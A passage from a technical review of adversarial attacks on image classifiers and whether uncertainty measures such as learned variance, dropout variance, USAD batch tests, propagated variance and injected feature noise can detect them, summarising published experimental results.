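More generally, suppose all pixels matter equally and more than half of the changes, a share $q$, raise $h$. An attacker who holds $h$ constant then keeps a fraction $2(1-q)$ of the effect on the margin. If $q$ were 88%, the higher of the two figures that Tuna and colleagues found for dropout variance, the margin would fall by 2.9, still enough to change the label of an image with a margin of 2. The detector would protect that image only if $q$ were above about 92%. Nobody appears to have measured $q$ for a trained variance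 head.

Sometimes the attacker may face no trade-off. In the earlier two-class example, after four small steps the learned variance had returned to its starting value of 8.0 and the margin was already −2.5. An attacker who stopped there would have a misclassified image with the same variance as the original.

These attacks are possible only because the learned variance depends on the image. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tried to raise the uncertainty of a linear regression model whose noise variance was the same for every input. They could raise only the epistemic part, by moving the input away from the training data. Because the model had little epistemic uncertainty when training data was plentiful, they cut the data to ten points to study the attack. An attacker can't change a constant noise variance by altering the input,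 so that variance also can't be used to detect adversarial inputs.

### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, each against up to three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that there is a detector. The second knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has to develop the attack on a substitute detector. The third knows everything, including the detector's parameters.

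A detector that stops the first attacker can catch careless attacks, and one that stops the second can catch attacks transferred from another network. Only a test against the third attacker can show that a detector withstands adaptive attacks. Most of the results in the previous two sections concern the first attacker.

Even attacks that weren't designed to evade a detector were harder to catch than the detectors' inventors had thought. Six of the ten detectors did much worse when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack of this kind. One of the six, a small network attached to the inner layers of a classifier, had caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of the stronger attacks and also flagged 28% of natural images. Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the border pixels of natural digits are nearly always black, and attacks had changed them. On CIFAR-10 photographs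 it found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

The dropout score of Feinman and colleagues did comparatively well, detecting 75% of the stronger attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their density score worked on digits but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

Some attacks evade an uncertainty detector without being designed to. Many of the attacks in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, for example, lowered the entropy, so a detector that flags high entropy would have missed them.

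### The price of evading a detector

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors when they knew how the detectors worked. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. The table shows how much larger the perturbations had to be, in average Euclidean length, to evade some of the detectors.

| Detector | Images | Length without the detector | Length needed to evade it |
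|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Density of training images | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Separate network that sees the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network attached to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

Dropout variance forced the largest increase in perturbation on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation had to be about five times as long. People still could not see it, but on digits the changes were becoming visible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". Their first attempt to evade it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, but they succeeded after choosing a better objective. A detector may therefore survive an adaptive attack because the attack was badly designed.

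The dropout score is hard to evade because it is random. The attacker does not know which units will be off, so the perturbation has to fool nearly every possible version of the network, which is about as hard as fooling a different network. A variance head lacks this protection because it normally gives the same $\sigma^2$ for the same image, and the random draws happen only after $\sigma^2$ is computed.

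Of the ten detectors, the network attached to the classifier's inner layers is the most similar to a variance head, because both compute an extra output from the classifier's features. Evading that detector took a perturbation only 34% larger than the one needed to fool the classifier alone. A variance head is not trained to recognise attacks, so it could be easier or harder to evade.

In one study, having to keep the uncertainty low barely hindered the attack. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a Gaussian process classifier on spam emails and on pairs of digits or items of clothing. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence and with uncertainty no higher than for the original. They succeeded every time, although the confidence was often slightly below the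 target, at about 94.8%.

Dropping the condition on uncertainty made the changes hardly any smaller. For digits that were either a 3 or an 8, the average size was 0.029 without the condition and 0.030 with it. These were easy two-class tasks with only 750 training examples, so the figures may not carry over to large image classifiers. But the results show that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal on a wrong answer.

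### Attacks prepared on another network

An attacker without access to the network can train a similar one and attack that instead. Carlini and Wagner did this for the dropout score, using different training images for the two networks. On digits, 90% of the attacks that evaded the score on the first network also worked on the second. Making the perturbation 15% longer raised this to 98%.

Grosse and colleagues got a similar result between two different kinds of model. They tested a Bayesian neural network on the images they had made to attack the Gaussian process, and it misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. But when they transferred an ordinary attack from a standard network, the Bayesian network was usually uncertain about the images it got wrong. Transferred attacks can therefore be hard to detect, particularly if the attacker has also targeted the substitute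 model's uncertainty.

It is unclear whether an attack built on a substitute network would also evade a detector that uses learned variance. Because the labels do not determine the variance, an attacker might keep the substitute's variance normal and still change the target network's. This could give the detector some protection against transferred attacks, but the protection would depend on how similarly the two networks had learned their variances, and a defender could not rely on it.

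### Attacking confidence and leaving the label alone

An attacker may want to alter only the classifier's confidence. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv lowered classifiers' confidence in their correct answers and raised it in their wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. Monitoring only accuracy would not reveal the attack, but anyone who used the confidence to decide which answers to trust would choose the wrong ones.

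They tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the black-box version, they prepared the attack on other networks and could obtain only predicted labels from the target. They measured the damage by averaging the error rate among accepted predictions over all possible confidence thresholds. With changes of at most about 1.3 grey levels, this average rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a ResNet-50, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. For EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 6.9% to 18.5%. The increase may have been larger for the ResNet-50 because the attack was prepared on ten other ResNet-50s.

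After the attack with full access to EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. But the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with an extra output trained to decide which images to reject. Of these experiments, this is the closest to an attack on a variance head, because the extra output is learned and depends on the image. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet built on VGG16, an older image classifier, misclassified 0.67% of the images it accepted. An attack on the extra output raised this to 7.72%, and an attack on the softmax score raised it to 8.29%. The softmax attack worked without the gradient of the extra output, probably because that output used the same features as the class scores. An attack on the class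 scores might disturb a learned variance in the same way.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of attack on CIFAR-10. It measured aleatoric uncertainty by entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the sampled predictions. The most effective way to lower both was to push the image further towards the class the network already predicted, which worked better than minimising the variance directly.

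When the attack pushed images towards a wrong class instead, the uncertainty first rose and then fell. Evaluations usually keep the first misclassified image, so they measure the uncertainty while it is still high. Keeping the image with the lowest uncertainty made the rise disappear.

Ensembles were the least robust method in Ledda and colleagues' comparison. With pixel changes limited to 8 grey levels, attacks reduced the variance to about a millionth for ensembles of five networks and to about a ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, had found ensembles more resilient than a single network. The two results are compatible because Ledda and colleagues measured how low an attacker could push the uncertainty, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether wrong answers ended up looking more certain than right ones.

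Raising the uncertainty can also be an attack. If human analysts check the uncertain cases, as in NIST's phishing example, an attacker could flood them with harmless images that the classifier is uncertain about. Arce and colleagues tested a small Bayesian network and found it easier to raise its entropy on handwritten digits than to lower it on unfamiliar letters. If that holds for a learned variance, false alarms may be easier to cause than missed attacks.

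### Making unfamiliar images look certain

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked images that the classifiers should have rejected. They showed pictures of letters to networks trained on digits, and house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks rejected any image whose highest class probability was below 0.9. The table gives the share of images they rejected before and after the attack.

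| Method | Letters, before | Letters, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

Fortuin and colleagues made HetSNGP by adding a learned variance to SNGP, one of the three methods. All three are designed to detect when an image is far from the training data. A distance term may therefore help with naturally unfamiliar images, but it is unreliable when an attacker is trying to make images look familiar. No method was the most robust on both data sets, so a test on one is weak evidence about the other.

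The attack lowered the rejection rate for house numbers much less with an ensemble trained on adversarial images, from 98% to 90%. The comparison is not fair, though, because Zeng and colleagues gave the attack only one step against ensembles and ten against the other methods. When they allowed perturbations four times as large, the rate fell to 70%. With an ordinary ensemble, larger steps raised the entropy instead of lowering it, probably because a single large step overshot.

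### Adversarial training

Training on adversarial images might make the uncertainty harder to manipulate, even though its purpose is to protect the predicted class. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give a theoretical argument for this with two classes and unlimited data. Let $z$ be the true probability of a class for some image. Ordinary training does best by predicting exactly $z$. Suppose an attacker can lower the predicted probability of the labelled class by $\beta$, whichever label the image has. The average loss is then

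$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the prediction for the clean image. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best prediction is 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident than the data justify. The researchers argue that an attacker who wants very low entropy must then reduce it by a larger amount. To raise entropy to its maximum, the attacker would have to move the image to the boundary between the classes, which adversarial training makes difficult.

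The second part of this argument is stronger than the first, because a higher starting entropy does not by itself limit how far an attacker can lower the entropy. The researchers also note that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

The theory also leaves open how adversarial training would affect a learned variance. In the two-class approximation, a margin of 2.2 with no variance gives a probability of 0.9. The network could lower this to 0.82 by reducing the margin to 1.5, or by keeping the margin and raising the variance to 2.8. Adversarial training might therefore raise the learned variance of clean images or leave it unchanged.

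Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They attacked 8,000 images from each data set twice, once to maximize the entropy and once to minimize it. The difference between the two results is the *uncertainty span*. Its average was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, whose maximum possible entropy is 2.30, and between 1.35 and 2.27 for the ImageNet models, whose maximum is 6.91.

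The remaining CIFAR-10 model had a span of only 0.15, but the researchers marked that figure as unreliable because the model's design interferes with gradient-based attacks. All 23 models were robust, so the spans alone do not show how much adversarial training helped.

Most of the models were underconfident before the attack, as the theory predicts. After the attack that lowered entropy, ten of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet models were still not overconfident on average. But resistance to ordinary attacks was only loosely related to the span. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest span classified 63.9% of images correctly under ordinary attack, compared with 52.5% for one of those with the smallest spans.

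That model with the largest span also did badly when the researchers disguised photographs from ten new classes as familiar ones. The AUROC of its entropy for spotting the new classes fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the model was now usually more certain about the unfamiliar photographs than the familiar ones. Five other models kept AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Some models resist the attack, but adversarial training does not guarantee resistance. The study covers only entropy, which the researchers treat as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and its attacks were not exhaustive.

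Galil and El-Yaniv concluded in 2021, from one adversarially trained model, that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. A small span may not stop that attack, because the attack only has to reverse the order of images by uncertainty. If a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.5 and a wrong one has 0.8, raising the first by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.2 makes the wrong one look safer. Defenders who compare images by uncertainty therefore need smaller spans than those who only want to avoid extreme values.

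More recent work has tried to train for accuracy and reliable uncertainty together. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares six existing kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and finds that better accuracy under attack often does not come with more reliable uncertainty estimates. With three of the strongest methods, users who tolerated errors in 5% of the predictions they accepted could accept predictions for only 18% to 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

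The researchers' own method, EV-AT, trains on images that distort the network's evidence for each class as much as possible, and penalises the distortion. Its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. Its entropy also better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, the attacks in the final tests targeted only the class, so the results apply only to attacks that ignore the uncertainty estimate. Training on attacks against the evidence did not clearly help even there, since training on ordinary attacks against the class gave almost the same accuracy and a slightly better uncertainty ranking. Training on attacks against the evidence might still help against an attacker who targets the entropy, but the researchers did not test that.

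## Variance that is measured, propagated or injected

Several papers on adversarial images report a "variance" that does not come from a variance head. Researchers may measure how widely a network's internal features are spread, calculate how far noise in the pixels would spread the output, or add random variation to the features. A result about any of these is easy to mistake for evidence about the learned variance.

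### Testing a batch of images

The detector in *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean images and flags the batch if the two differ by more than chance would explain. It calculates two statistics from the features in the classifier's last hidden layer.

The *variance discrepancy* (VD) compares how spread out the reference set and the batch are. The similarity of two images is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as the features move apart, using the same formula as Feinman and colleagues' density score. The spread $V$ of a set is one minus the average similarity between its images, and VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.8 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4, and VD is 0.04. Because the difference is squared, VD rises whether the batch is more or less spread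 out than the reference set.

The *perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* (PCD) measures how each image's features react to noise. The software makes 200 copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to each, and calculates the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then compares the matrices from the batch with those from the reference set, using a similarity $\rho$ between matrices:

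$$\text{PCD} = \overline{\rho}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \overline{\rho}_{\text{batch, batch}} - 2\,\overline{\rho}_{\text{ref, batch}}$$

Each bar stands for an average over pairs of images. If the features in both sets react to noise in the same way, the three averages are about equal and PCD is close to zero. The full detector combines VD and PCD, accounting for how much each varies among clean images and how strongly the two are correlated.

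A permutation test sets the threshold. The software pools the batch and the reference set, randomly splits the images into new sets of the same sizes, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 100 times. If the batch came from the same source as the reference set, the original split is equivalent to another random split, so its statistic should not be unusually large. The detector flags the batch if at most four of the 100 random splits give a statistic at least as large as the original, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

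On CIFAR-10, with PGD changes of up to 4 grey levels, the detector flagged essentially every batch of 10 successful attack images. The best earlier method of this type flagged 75.2%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2 grey levels and batches of 50, the detector flagged 81.3% of PGD batches but only 31.2% of batches made with FGSM, a one-step attack.

The researchers also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. The table shows the share of attacked batches that each version flagged.

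| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

VD was the better statistic against ordinary attacks but was easier to evade. The combined detector worked well here, but it flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 under an adaptive version of the C&W attack. The changes in that attack had an average length of 0.072, less than a tenth of the 0.87 that a limit of 4 grey levels allows, so they may have been harder to detect simply because they were smaller. Both adaptive attacks gave the detector's statistic a fixed weight of 1, so an attacker who tuned the weight might do better.

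### A natural change that is not noise

The permutation test checks only whether two sets of images differ, so a harmless change could also trigger an alarm, as the researchers acknowledge. They measured how often this happens using CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. In batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.77% of the harmless batches and VD 9.75%, somewhat above the intended 5%. Both flagged every batch of PGD images.

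The AUROC between CIFAR-10.1 batches and attacked batches was 0.9996 for PCD and 1.0000 for VD, so the thresholds could be higher. With thresholds that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still detected 99.57% of the attacked batches and VD detected 99.93%. Choosing such a threshold requires examples of the harmless change in advance.

These AUROCs are for batches, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones for single images. Suppose a score is normally distributed with the same spread for harmless and attacked images, and has a single-image AUROC of 0.68. Averaging it over batches of 50 independent images would raise the AUROC to 0.9996. Averaging would also help a learned variance, so a difference too small to be useful for one image might be obvious in a batch.

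CIFAR-10.1 is also a poor test of natural noise, because its images are ordinary photographs without added grain, blur or compression. The study tested no other harmless change, so nobody knows how often the detector would flag a batch of grainy photographs.

PCD may produce false alarms. In an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data, moving points closer to a decision boundary without changing their overall spread raised PCD from 0.0000 at a distance of 0.5 to 1.64 at a distance of 0.02, while VD hardly changed. Sensor noise can also move an image closer to a boundary, which would raise PCD without any attack. The deepfake detector discussed earlier, which also relied on instability under small alterations, had this problem with JPEG compression.

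### When attacks are rare

An attacker may send one adversarial image among many ordinary ones. The test used 100 reference images and mixed clean images with PGD images whose pixels were changed by at most 8 grey levels. The table gives the share of batches that the combined detector flagged.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
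| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

At 1%, the detector flagged hardly more batches than the 5% expected from false alarms. (The batches of 50 in that row contained no adversarial images at all, since 1% of 50 is less than one image.)

Larger batches helped less than one might expect because the reference set stayed the same size. With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the batch, the power depends on the effective sample size

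$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000. It can't exceed 100 for any batch size.

The researchers show that halving the share of adversarial images requires roughly four times the effective sample size for the same power. A batch of 50 with 10% adversarial images gave a power of 0.650. Reaching that power at 5% would take an effective sample size of about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images. This fits the table, where power at 5% reaches only 0.396. A defender who expects rare attacks therefore needs more reference images as well as larger batches.

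Checking images one at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks, as in the earlier example of 100 adversarial images in 100,000.

An alarm for a batch also doesn't identify which images caused it. The researchers suggest ranking the images by how much each adds to the statistic, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

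### Carrying noise through the network

PCD estimates a covariance by feeding many noisy copies of an image through the network. One can also calculate it approximately without random samples, by starting with an assumed amount of pixel noise and working out how each layer changes it. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the general procedure. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, then an input with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ gives an output with

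$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \Sigma' = W\Sigma W^\top$$

These two formulas are exact. The difficulty lies in the nonlinear steps between such layers, which generally turn a normal distribution into something else.

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, replace each nonlinear step with a straight-line approximation at the current value. The most common nonlinear step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Their rule therefore passes on both the mean and the noise if the mean is positive, and sets both to zero otherwise. For a whole network, the result is

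$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,J^\top$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel. The method leaves the network's ordinary output unchanged, so it works on a network that somebody has already trained.

The earlier cat example already contained a propagated standard deviation: the 0.22 by which random noise of 4 grey levels typically changed the margin.

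The approximation can be accurate for real classifiers. Petersen and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared the predicted class distribution with the results of 5,000 noisy samples per image. On average, the two distributions differed by 0.07% of the total probability for input noise of 0.01 and by 3.7% for noise of 0.1.

In a small five-layer network, a version that tracked the variances but not the covariances estimated the output's standard deviation at between 1% and 2% of its true size. But with a ResNet-18, the full calculation took 251 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 9.85 seconds for ordinary training.

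### Sensitivity is not noise

A propagated variance measures how sensitive the network is to an amount of pixel noise chosen by the user, not how much noise the photograph contains. If the user assumes noise of 4 grey levels for both a sharp photograph and a grainy one, the results can differ only if the network's derivatives differ between the two. The calculation also uses no labels, whereas a variance head learns from how well the network's predictions fit the labels.

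If the margin were exactly linear in the pixels, its derivatives would be the same everywhere. The clean cat, the copy with random noise and the attacked copy would then all have a propagated standard deviation of 0.22. Any difference between them must come from the network's curvature, and there is no general rule for which of the three should have the highest value.

Dividing the margin by its propagated standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations between an image and the decision boundary. In the linear example, the clean cat image has a margin of 2 and is 9 standard deviations from the boundary. After the one-step attack, the wrong class leads by 10.3, or about 46 standard deviations, so the attacked image would look more stable than the original. An attack that stopped just past the boundary would look unstable, but so would a natural image close to the boundary.

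Under the linear approximation, doubling the assumed noise level multiplies every output variance by four, so the order of the images doesn't change, and neither does any AUROC calculated from the variance alone.

Petersen and colleagues did not test whether their variance separates attacked images from noisy ones. Their closest experiment ran a digit classifier on an equal mix of digits and letters, where a good score should reject the letters. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. The error rate was 21.4% using the entropy of the softmax probabilities and 20.4% using an entropy that accounted for propagated Gaussian noise. Assuming Cauchy noise instead, which produces extreme values more often, lowered it to 19.2%. A perfect score would have given 12.5%, so the improvement was modest.

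They also tested regression with a network that output a mean and a variance, adding the variance propagated from the inputs to the learned variance. On concrete-strength data, the intervals were meant to contain 95% of the true values. The learned variance alone gave intervals with an average width of 0.32 that contained 94% of them. Including the propagated variance during training and testing reduced the average width to 0.28 with the same coverage. The combined method had the narrowest intervals on five of eight data sets, including ties, which suggests that the two variances can complement each other. None of these tests involved an attack.

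### Training against propagated noise

Propagated variance can also help during training. For each wrong class, Petersen and colleagues calculate the probability that the true class has the higher score:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two scores, $v$ is the propagated variance of that difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. When the true class is ahead, a smaller $v$ gives a higher probability. To reduce $v$, the network has to become less sensitive to the input pixels, whereas a variance head could just output a smaller number.

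Networks trained this way classified handwritten digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 much more accurately than ordinary networks did. Under PGD attacks limited to 16 grey levels, the best version classified 85% of images correctly, compared with 14% for ordinary training. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for some of the pixels, so missing gradients do not explain the high accuracy. They say the method is still less robust than training designed for the purpose, such as adversarial training.

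These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not whether the variance reveals an attack. The same is true of most results in *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, which propagates uncertainty from the weights instead of the pixels.

### Adding variation to the features

Other defences inject random variation into the network itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, insert a step called FSU after a hidden layer. The layer produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each of its channels. FSU randomly changes the mean and standard deviation of each map:

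$$\hat\mu = \mu + \alpha\,\epsilon_1 S_\mu, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sigma + \beta\,\epsilon_2 S_\sigma$$

$$\hat z = \hat\sigma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \hat\mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of one map, and $z$ is a value in it. $S_\mu$ and $S_\sigma$ measure how much these means and standard deviations vary between the images in the batch. The $\epsilon$ values are standard normal random numbers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength. For example, if a map has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and FSU changes them to 1.5 and 2.2, a value of 3 becomes 3.7.

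The idea came from the researchers' observation that the means and standard deviations of the maps differed less between images under attack. FSU adds some of that variation back. In *USAD*, by contrast, the features of attacked images were markedly more spread out than those of clean ones. The two studies used different networks and measures, so both results may be right, but attacks evidently don't always change the spread of the features in the same direction.

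On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 grey levels, FSU raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under PGD from 5.3% to 69.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.2% to 91.6%. FSU helped less in a stronger test, which used AutoAttack on an adversarially trained network. That network had 46.82% accuracy before it was fine-tuned with FSU. The best of 15 settings raised this to 47.10%, and seven settings lowered it.

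The results for the C&W attack are also hard to interpret. For one CIFAR-100 network, FSU raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 59.0%, slightly above its 58.8% on clean images. An attack that doesn't reduce accuracy below the clean-image level is probably missing errors that exist. Random changes make gradients noisy, as in Däubener and Fischer's experiments, and an attacker who averaged the gradient over many draws might succeed more often.

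*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares injected noise that has the same size everywhere, a separate size for each component, or a full covariance matrix, which also lets the components vary together. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

| Test | No injected noise | Same size | Separate sizes | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
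| One-step attack | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Impulse noise | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The full covariance worked best against both attacks and both kinds of natural noise. This robustness is good for a classifier, but it doesn't help to tell attacks from noise. If a defence made the network respond identically to the clean, noisy and attacked images of the cat, all three would get the right label and the output would show no sign of the attack. A perfect detector could also flag every attacked image while the classifier still mislabelled the cat as a dog.

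FSU might still help detect attacks as a by-product. On CIFAR-10, it changed the predicted class for 7.7% of clean images and 82.0% of PGD images. A detector could flag images whose class changes, but Wang and colleagues did not test this or report how often the class changes for images with random noise. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for a perturbation that keeps the same wrong label under FSU's random changes.

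Some earlier defences learn the size of the injected noise during training. A noise level stored as a fixed parameter is literally learned, but it can't flag any image because it is the same for all of them. The constant noise variance in the regression model of Arce and colleagues has the same limitation.

### What each method needs

The table compares what the methods require once the classifier is in use.

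| Method | Images needed at once | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | One | A trained variance head; a threshold if it is to flag images |
| USAD | A batch (10 to 1,000 in the tests) | Clean reference images and access to internal features |
| Propagated variance | One | An assumed noise level and the network's derivatives |
| FSU | A batch (1,000 in the tests) | Strengths for the random changes |

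FSU needs a batch because the differences between images determine the size of its changes. With a single image, $S_\mu$ and $S_\sigma$ would be zero and FSU would change nothing.

A phone checking a single photograph could use a learned or propagated variance but not USAD. An online service that receives thousands of images an hour could run USAD on recent uploads, provided its reference set resembles them. If many users take pictures at night, the reference set should include grainy night photographs, or the detector may flag the grain. Choosing a threshold for a learned variance also requires images similar to those being checked, because the labels do not fix the variance's scale and ordinary noise may raise or lower the variance.
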